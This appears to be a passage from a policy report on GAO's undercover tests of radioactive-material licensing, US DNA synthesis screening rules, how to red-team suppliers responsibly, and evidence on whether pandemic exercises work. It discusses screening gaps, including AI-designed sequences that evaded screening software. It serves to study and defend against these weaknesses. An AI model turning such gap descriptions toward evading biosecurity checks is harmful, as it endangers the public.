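GAO informed the NRC in October 2015, nine months before publishing its report. According to the NRC's *Response to the 2016 GAO Audit and Investigation*, the state then revoked the licence and warned the suppliers, and its own inquiry found that the reviewer had not followed all its procedures. The NRC also sent a non-public letter to every state with a licensing agreement, asked them to assess their own practice, and held three online training sessions before Christmas.

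A third test, begun in 2020, examined purchases instead of licence applications. GAO's *Preventing a Dirty Bomb* (2022) reports that investigators bought category 3 quantities of radioactive material from two American sellers and refused the deliveries. The NRC's *Response to the 2022 GAO Audit and Investigation* adds that a third order failed because the fraud was noticed.

| What the NRC or the states did | Time after GAO told the NRC |
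|---|---|
| Suspended NRC licensing (2007) | Immediately |
| Issued stricter interim guidance (2007) | 11 days |
| Made visits to unknown applicants compulsory for NRC offices (2008) | About 15 months |
| Did the same in the states (2009) | About 21 months |
| Retrained staff after the second test (2015) | First session within seven weeks |
| Required sellers to check every category 3 buyer's licence with the regulator | Not done by March 2026, more than ten years after the second test |

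The NRC acted quickly where officials could issue guidance or run a course. The last change needs a new regulation, which the agency has debated for years. Its staff advised against the change in 2017. The commissioners later sent a draft rule through the regulatory process, but staff told GAO in March 2024 that the commissioners had split 2–2 on it. The proposal failed despite GAO's three tests.

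The commissioners who opposed the rule may have had a reasonable case. After the second test, the NRC called its regulations adequate for the risk, and a new check would take sellers and regulators time. GAO counters that a single category 3 quantity in a dirty bomb could cause billions of dollars of economic harm. An undercover test can show that the existing rule sometimes fails, but not whether the fix is worthwhile.

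Official records can also list a weakness as fixed when it isn't. One of GAO's 2007 recommendations concerned the security of the licences themselves. GAO's *Nuclear Security* (2007) marks it as implemented because of new guidance on meeting applicants, but that guidance dealt with a different weakness. Fifteen years later GAO made much the same recommendation again, and the NRC now expects to finish the work in early 2027.

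### What DNA screening is meant to do

A laboratory orders synthetic DNA by sending a supplier a text file of the sequence it wants. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, whose company sells synthetic DNA, explains that suppliers usually compare the sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins. If something looks dangerous, the supplier investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use before deciding whether to fill the order.

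The check therefore has two parts. Software flags a sequence, and then someone at the company judges whether the customer's reason for ordering it is true, which resembles licensing. A vaccine researcher, for example, may have an excellent reason to order a flagged sequence.

Members of the main industry group follow a common protocol, but Gammack calls the arrangement "largely an honor system". Screening costs money, delays some orders and sometimes means refusing a sale, which a less careful competitor may then win. Gammack would gain from a rule that put the same costs on his competitors, but he could still be right about the incentive to screen less carefully.

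Authorised tests have found that screening is uneven between suppliers. Microsoft-led research published in *Science* in 2025 found that some AI-designed sequences got past the screening software of the time, and suppliers updated their software in response. Gammack expects more such failures as AI designs become less like known threats.

### From voluntary guidance to the 2026 policy

American guidance on screening began in 2010 as voluntary best practice, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In April 2024, the White House science office (OSTP) issued its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) under President Biden's executive order on AI. Anyone with federal money for life sciences research would have to buy synthetic DNA, and machines that make it, from companies that screen, but the framework put no direct duty on suppliers.

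On 5 May 2025, President Trump ordered the science office to revise or replace the framework within 90 days. The deadline passed in August 2025, and Legis1 reports that no replacement had appeared by July 2026. A stricter standard was due to start on 13 October 2026. It would require suppliers to look for sequences with dangerous functions, even if they don't resemble a listed pathogen. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) reports that eleven days before that date, the government had still not issued its promised guidance on how to comply.

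In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI, along with leaders of American companies that make DNA, signed an open letter asking Congress to make screening compulsory (FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026)). Senator Jon Ossoff cited the letter when he wrote to the science office later that month (Ossoff (2026)).

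The replacement policy came out on 5 November 2026, 15 months late. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its main requirements. Federally funded laboratories must buy from certified suppliers, which must verify customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Machines that make DNA inside a laboratory may run only jobs that approved screening software has authorised. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

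The most important change for testing is that suppliers can no longer just declare their own compliance. The federal agency NIST will set the standards, verify the screening software, and red-team both the software and the suppliers. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and become ineligible for federal money for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution.

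Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, but doubted that NIST would get enough money to do so much work in so little time, according to 王 (2026) in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting in *Science*. The policy makes NIST's duties subject to available funding. If the money runs short, red-teaming would be easy to postpone, because outsiders wouldn't know that a test had been skipped.

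The policy also leaves out privately funded laboratories, companies and individuals. A supplier that serves both federal grantees and private customers may decide to screen everyone, but one with only private customers has little reason to follow it. 王 also quotes Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins, who says screening is just one of many tools and wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

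Congress could close the gap. In January 2026, Senator Tom Cotton introduced S. 3741, which would direct the Commerce Department to require all gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers, and would create a place at NIST for testing biosecurity tools (Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*). A House bill, H.R. 10197, followed on 31 August and went to committee (PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197* (2026)). NTI wants Congress to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress. Bills lapse when a Congress ends, so sponsors would have to reintroduce the text in the new year.

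The EU is considering its own rules in a proposed Biotech Act. In the meantime, American rules may spread abroad, because foreign suppliers that want American customers will have to meet them. Hopkins expects this commercial pressure to spread them more than diplomacy will. It could help a country such as Australia, whose import permits don't require screening, but only where suppliers screen orders to every country.

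### Conditions for a responsible test

GAO's investigators had clear authority because members of Congress had asked for the work and professional standards governed it. A researcher who ran the same kind of test without permission could break the law, and a supplier would have no way to tell her from a criminal. NIST should be able to test DNA suppliers that want certification. It is less clear who could test suppliers that don't seek it, and they may need testing most. A law covering the whole market could give an agency that power.

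Law enforcement has to know about the test in advance. Under the new policy, suppliers report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, so an unannounced test could start a real investigation even if the supplier handled it perfectly. Only a few officials should know, to keep the test realistic. With their help, the testers could also measure how long the supplier's report took to reach someone who could act on it. The test would then cover both regulation and response, which most exercises test separately.

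The material must be harmless even if everything goes wrong. GAO obtained only offers of sale in its first two tests and returned the goods in the third. A DNA test should likewise order something that would be harmless even if the supplier made it and the parcel was lost. Independent biosafety specialists should confirm this beforehand, since the testers may judge their own design too favorably.

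Testers should then tell the people who can repair the weakness before they tell the public. GAO gave the NRC about six weeks' warning in 2007, nine months' warning after the second test, and about four months' warning in 2022. A DNA supplier might retrain its staff in a few weeks. A fault in shared screening software would take longer to fix, because the maker has to correct it and every company using it has to install the new version. A fixed publication date keeps the findings from staying secret permanently.

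The last condition is that the test be repeated. Eight years passed between GAO's first two rounds of applications, long enough for staff to return to bad habits or for new staff to join without learning the correct practice. Biological design tools change much faster than licensing forms, so testing DNA suppliers again every year seems a sensible minimum. Each retest should use a new order, because a supplier may pass by recognising the old one.

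### Should testers publish the failures?

Publishing a failure can help an attacker. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, written for the biosecurity organisation Sentinel Bio, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) say that policies and disclosures should preserve "strategic ambiguity" about which suppliers might let a dangerous order through. They also want 90% of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic red-teaming by 2030. If the industry reaches this target, an attacker who doesn't know which suppliers are weak would have a 90% chance of picking one that catches the order and can report it. A published list of the other 10% would remove that risk for the attacker.

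The argument for publication is that unpublished failures go unrepaired. One example is the unfinished actions from Exercise Alice, which British councils had not heard of. Publication also lets legislators see whether an agency has kept its promises. Without GAO's public record, few people would know that the NRC's draft rule had failed in a tied vote.

That record only partly supports the reply. The NRC suspended licensing in 2007 after a private warning, six weeks before the public heard anything, though it may have expected a Senate hearing. The duty on sellers was publicly recommended in 2016 and still doesn't exist, so anyone who wanted to exploit the gap has had ten years to read about it. Publishing a gap without fixing it may be worse than keeping it secret.

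Testers can publish what legislators need to know: how many suppliers failed, which rule was responsible, and who has to change it by when. Legislators don't need the suppliers' names or the method, which could help an attacker, so testers can withhold them. GAO did something similar in 2022, when it kept further details of its test for a restricted version of its report.

Certification makes it difficult to hide test results completely, because laboratories have to know which suppliers they may use. If NIST removes a company from the list after a failed test, competitors and attackers may guess why. NIST could reduce the danger by requiring the company to stop filling sensitive orders before the list changes, and to resume only after passing a retest. The NRC did roughly this in 2007, when it stopped using its licensing system in its existing form before the Senate heard how the system had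 failed.

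## Do exercises improve the response?

GAO could apply for another licence to check whether its undercover tests had changed anything, but researchers cannot rerun a pandemic to check whether an exercise helped. They have instead asked participants what they learned, and compared exercise reports with later failures and countries' preparedness scores with their death rates. These studies show fairly consistently that participants learn something, but there is much less evidence that they then respond better to a real emergency.

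### What the reviews measured

Education researchers often use the Kirkpatrick model, which sorts the effects of training into four levels: whether participants liked it, what they learned, whether they later behaved differently, and whether results improved. Governments pay for exercises mainly to improve results, but most studies measure nothing beyond what people learned.

The most cited review on this question is *What is The Value of Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises?* (2017), by Elena Skryabina and colleagues. They searched four medical databases and analysed 86 studies, 65 of them American. After an exercise, participants knew more about plans and procedures, felt more confident and better understood each other's roles. Organisations most often reported that they had found gaps in their plans. Only a few studies looked at long-term effects on daily work or on the response to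 a real emergency, so the researchers could not tell whether the improvements lasted. ASPR TRACIE's *Exercise Program Topic Collection* (2026), a US government reading list for health emergency planners, still recommends the review and notes this limitation.

Newer reviews have not filled the gap. Chambers, Khan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing the design, conduct and evaluation of public health emergency preparedness exercises*, screened 353 search results as well as the 86 older studies, and kept 15. Ten of these evaluated a single exercise, and only six gave enough information to meet more than half of the reviewers' quality criteria. The reviewers mainly wanted to know how to design better exercises, but they too call the effect of exercises on real responses an underdeveloped subject.

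Praise for exercises can go beyond the evidence. Evidence Aid's *Simulation exercises for disaster preparedness* (2024) summarises a review of 29 articles and calls exercises an excellent tool for improving disaster planning and response. That review, *Systematic review on the current state of disaster preparation Simulation Exercises (SimEx)* (2023) by Mahdi, Jafri and colleagues, states that too little research exists to know whether the usual ways of assessing an exercise work.

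Many of those assessments are questionnaires. *Preparing for the next respiratory pathogen pandemic* describes a WHO tabletop exercise after which more than 85% of participants in the Cook Islands and Mongolia agreed that they were better prepared. They may have been right, but people tend to think well of a shared task they have just spent a day on. Participants can also be critical. In *Using exercises to improve public health preparedness*, which covers exercises in Asia, the Middle East and Africa, participants gave their lowest ratings to how well the exercises identified key gaps. Organisations in the 2017 review reported that benefit more often than any other.

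Agboola, McCarthy and Biddinger (2013) found in *Impact of Emergency Preparedness Exercise on Performance* that organisations that exercised more often performed better. Hospital size and the number of recent training courses made no difference. The result is encouraging, but well-managed hospitals are more likely both to hold exercises and to perform well, and the study could not fully separate the effect of exercises from that of good management.

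### The Manchester Arena bombing

The best direct evidence comes from a bombing rather than an outbreak. In March 2017 health workers in Manchester held two exercises on a mass-casualty attack. The first, Elsa, was a tabletop exercise with 108 participants. In the second, Socrates, held a week later, ambulance and hospital staff responded in real time to a simulated attack at the airport with 187 casualties. On 22 May a suicide bomber killed 22 people at the Manchester Arena, and 116 more needed medical treatment.

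*The role of emergency preparedness exercises* (Skryabina, Betts and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 86 health workers who had responded to attacks in Britain, 79 of them in Manchester. Thirty-six had taken part in a recent exercise and 50 had not. The two groups differed on only one of 18 measures of how the response had gone. Exercise participants felt that their training had prepared them better, but they rated their own performance almost the same as the others did and were no clearer about their roles.

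The exercises may still have made a difference. The two groups worked side by side that night, and some staff said they had relied on colleagues who had been through Socrates. If the exercises improved the whole hospital's response, comparing staff within it would not show the improvement.

The interviews are more persuasive because they describe specific decisions. After the bombing, managers used the region's new but unfinished plan for distributing casualties between hospitals, partly because it had seemed to work in the Socrates exercise. One hospital had fixed a problem with blood supplies. A staff member kept operating theatre space free for head injuries, which they had not known to do before the exercise. Of the Socrates participants, 86% said the exercise had made a difference to their response, compared with 38% of Elsa participants. That fits the idea that acting out a plan prepares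 people better than discussing it, although several people had attended both exercises.

Skryabina and colleagues call their findings "strong objective evidence" that exercises improved the response. "Objective" goes too far, because the findings were self-reported by responders and most of the researchers worked for Public Health England, which one interviewee said had helped to test the plan. The exercises were also unusually well timed, taking place two months before the attack, with a similar scenario and similar numbers. One responder wondered whether they would have managed as well after six months, and ministers who rehearse for a pandemic may not face one for ten years.

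### Old warnings and Covid-19

Pandemic exercises before 2020 were fairly good at finding weaknesses. *Assessing public health preparedness and response in the European Union* compared ten lessons that the European Commission drew from Covid-19 with recommendations from earlier European exercises and reviews. Eight of the ten lessons closely matched an earlier recommendation. Five exercises between 2005 and 2018 had each led to a recommendation similar to the Commission's first lesson, on better surveillance and more complete data.

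*Simulation exercises and after action reviews* found a similar overlap worldwide. Reports from 2016 to 2019 had identified poor community engagement, trouble setting up a single command, and inadequate infection control and supplies. Countries then experienced all of these problems during Covid-19.

Some of these matches are less impressive than they sound. One of the Commission's lessons is that preparedness needs constant investment and review, which a planner could have written after almost any exercise. A match is also weak evidence of whether the exercise was useful. If an exercise led someone to fix a problem in 2010, the problem would not have appeared among the lessons of Covid-19, so the comparison finds only the recommendations that failed.

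Exercises can also direct attention to the wrong threat or the wrong phase of an epidemic. *Lessons from COVID-19 for GCR governance* notes that most countries' exercises were about influenza, and suggests that this may have left them less ready for other viruses. Cygnus and Crimson Contagion began in the middle of an epidemic, but *Pandemic influenza preparedness and health systems challenges in Asia* reports the opposite problem in six Asian countries, where most exercises concentrated on early containment and neglected what would follow if it failed.

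### Preparedness scores and deaths

Researchers can use the Global Health Security (GHS) Index to compare many countries. NTI and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security produce it by scoring 195 countries on 140 questions in six categories, according to *Impact of pre-COVID-19 epidemic preparedness on the trajectory of the pandemic*. Exercising response plans makes up 13.7% of the response category.

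*The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score*, an early study, examined deaths up to July 2020 and found that countries with higher scores tended to have slightly more deaths rather than fewer. The correlation was 0.31, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

Timing explains part of this. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, tracked the correlation between preparedness scores and death rates in the large EU countries and Britain. It was 0.52 at first, but had disappeared by the end of 2020. By July 2021 it was −0.55, meaning that better-prepared countries tended to have lower death rates.

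Richer countries also count deaths more completely and have older populations, and older people were much more likely to die of Covid-19. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* corrected for these differences one at a time, using deaths in the first 300 days and adjusting for income. For each 10% increase in the index, reported deaths were about 3% higher. Deaths were 7% lower after correcting for missing deaths, and 10% lower after also correcting for age. Only the last result came close to statistical significance.

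Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, extended this approach to 183 countries and two years. They used excess deaths, the number above what would have been normal without a pandemic, and calculated a ratio for each country:

ratio = excess deaths ÷ deaths expected if each age group had died of Covid-19 at the American rate

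A ratio of 2 means twice as many deaths as the country's age structure would predict at American rates. The average across the world's population was 1.79. After adjustment for income, each additional five points on the index was associated with a ratio 0.21 lower. A country scoring ten points higher than one with the average ratio would therefore be expected to have a ratio of about 1.37.

The result depends on whose estimates of excess deaths are correct. Ledesma and colleagues used estimates from the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation. When they instead used figures from WHO or *The Economist*, which rely more on reported Covid-19 deaths, the relationship disappeared. According to the GHS Index website, the researchers included staff of NTI, which helps produce the index, though they published the results that went against it.

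The study is inconclusive on exercises. A five-point rise in the score for exercising response plans went with a ratio 0.11 lower, but the plausible range ran from 0.29 lower to 0.06 higher. The result doesn't prove that exercises are ineffective, since the estimate is larger than the one for having emergency plans (0.07), which was statistically significant. A single score per country also can't distinguish an exercise like Alice, whose follow-up actions nobody finished, from one that led to a new laboratory test within weeks.

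Government effectiveness had a much stronger relationship with lower deaths than exercises did. Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion in *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic*. Across all 59 countries they studied, higher scores on the index went with fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. Most of that relationship disappeared once they separated advanced economies from emerging ones, which suggests that the index partly measures how rich and well run a country is. However, splitting 59 countries into two groups also makes a modest effect easy to miss.

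Geography also complicates the comparison. New Zealand's Public Health Communication Centre reports that higher scores strongly predicted lower excess mortality in non-island countries, but not to any meaningful degree in island ones. An island can keep a virus out by closing its borders, even if its hospitals are fairly mediocre.

### Why the effect is hard to establish

Large emergencies are rare, so a researcher who wants to compare 50 responses to a pandemic has to use 50 countries in the same pandemic, and those countries differ in far more than their exercises. Savoia, Agboola and Biddinger (2014) point out in *A Conceptual Framework to Measure Systems’ Performance during Emergency Preparedness Exercises* that this rarity leads planners to use exercises as a substitute for real data, but that little research shows how far exercise results support conclusions about real emergencies.

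It is also hard to find a comparison group, because authorities often require everybody to hold exercises, which leaves few places that have never held one. A 2006 American plan called on all states and communities to hold pandemic exercises, according to *The Effectiveness of Table-Top Exercises in Improving Pandemic Crisis Preparedness*. English hospitals must hold a tabletop exercise every year and a live one every three years.

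Organisations often design the exercises that test them. HHS designed Crimson Contagion, led the simulated response and wrote the report. It still criticised itself at length, so self-assessment is not always lenient. The more likely problem is that designers leave out possibilities they have not thought of, as British officials did with lockdowns.

After a crisis, the organisers of an exercise have good reasons to claim credit. Countries that had held joint exercises reported that these improved their response to the 2009 influenza pandemic, and South Korean officials praised their exercise of December 2019. Both claims are plausible, but agencies have little reason to publish journal articles about exercises that didn't help.

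A government could get better evidence at modest cost by staggering its exercises. For example, if it plans to train 40 local emergency teams over two years, it could randomly choose which 20 go first, then give all 40 the same unannounced drill after the first year and time them. The drill would not reproduce a pandemic, but comparing the two groups' times would separate the effect of the exercise from the quality of the team.

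### How little a short run can prove

A country that performs well in an exercise may simply have been lucky. Suppose that a particular failure, such as an unanswered emergency line, would occur in a fraction p of all responses. The chance that it never appears in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest failure rate that a clean record would still leave plausible:

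upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Runs without the failure | True failure rate could still be about |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 3 | 63% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Even after ten exercises without the failure, it could still occur in about one response in four. If national exercises were held every three years, as the UK Covid-19 Inquiry recommended, ten of them would take 27 years from first to last. By then the officials, plans and technology would have changed so much that the exercises would hardly count as repeats of the same test.

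Small drills, unlike large exercises, can be repeated often enough to estimate how often a system fails. If an official called the duty line once a week at random hours, she would make 59 calls in a little over a year. If someone answered every time, she could be fairly confident that the line fails less than 5% of the time. Large exercises are better suited to finding faults than to ruling them out, because a single failure shows that a fault exists.

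### The cases side by side

| Case | What it tested | Who took part | Were the findings published? | Who had to act | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOPOFF, 2000 | Response to a plague attack | Working officials and hospital staff | Yes | Colorado and federal agencies | A second exercise followed in 2003 |
| Dark Winter, 2001 | Advice to a president during a smallpox attack | Mostly former officials | Yes | White House and Congress | Probably helped direct a large vaccine purchase after 11 September |
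| Alice, 2016 | Containment of a coronavirus | Health officials | Not for years | Department of Health | Some actions partly done, with no owners |
| Cygnus, 2016 | Influenza near its peak | Over 950 people, including ministers | In 2020, after press reports | Several departments and four governments | A draft law, but 14 of 22 lessons incomplete in June 2020 |
| Crimson Contagion, 2019 | Influenza after 47 days | About 300 organisations | In 2020, after press reports | Congress, White House, agencies and states | Little visible before Covid-19 |
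| South Korea, 2019 | Identifying an unknown disease | 22 specialists | Yes, in 2020 | Mainly the agency that ran it | A new test, ready for use in 17 days |
| Munich, 2025 | Safeguards for biological design tools | 14 experts | Yes | Governments, developers and NTI | NTI's framework for managed access |
| Pegasus, 2025 | A new virus from first cases to epidemic | About 6,000 professionals in each phase | Only in part by late 2026 | Four governments and local bodies | Contributed to a new pandemic strategy |
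| RAND's Viral Uplift, published 2026 | Advice to a president on an AI-made virus | 119 people in ten groups | Yes | White House and agencies | Possibly some influence on RAND's own strategy |
| Australian stress test, 2025 | Law on five AI threats | 64 experts in a survey | Yes | Ministers and Parliament | Binding rules promised in 2026, after a hacking incident |
| GAO's undercover tests, 2007–2022 | Licensing and sale of radioactive material | Regulators and sellers, who didn't know | Yes, without sensitive details | NRC and states | Quick new guidance, but no duty on sellers to check every buyer |

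The clearest changes came when the body that had the finding could also act on it. South Korea's laboratory staff could develop a test, and the NRC could rewrite its own guidance. When several departments or a legislature had to agree, change usually came only after a shock, such as the September attacks or the OpenAI breach in Australia.

Publication seems to matter less, since South Korea acted before it published anything and the NRC left one gap open despite years of publicity. But most of these cases are well known, so the table can't show how often exercises succeed.

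### Old problems and new ones

Three problems recur in the response exercises. The first is unclear authority. Dark Winter's players didn't know who could order a quarantine, and in Crimson Contagion two agencies each thought they had a leading role. The second is shortages, including isolation rooms in Denver and needles and protective equipment in 2019. The third is late or conflicting information. In Cygnus, for example, British local groups planned with three different sets of figures. *Public Health Emergency Preparedness Exercises* lists similar weaknesses, including unclear leadership, limited surveillance and laboratory capacity, and poor planning for a surge of patients.

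The exercise format may exaggerate some of these problems. A two-day exercise with 20 agencies will show a lot of confusion between them and much less of the exhaustion that sets in after two months. But the same problems appeared in real outbreaks, so they are not just a product of the format. Officials already know that they may run out of masks, so they would learn more from testing whether a specific remedy works, for instance by timing how long a hospital waits for a delivery from the national stockpile.

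An AI-enabled attack would add the problems in the Norvia example, mainly getting evidence from a private company and restricting a model that hospitals use. Attribution was already a problem in Dark Winter, where players argued about who was responsible, but investigators would now also have to work out whether AI contributed.

There is less evidence for these problems than for the old ones. The public accounts of the RAND and Munich exercises mention no AI company that had to hand over records or obey an order, and the most informative real events, such as the rushed restriction of Claude Fable, involved hacking. No public after-action report yet describes serving officials rehearsing the response to an AI-enabled biological attack, so nobody knows whether getting the company's records, dealing with the model or deciding who was to blame would delay them longest.
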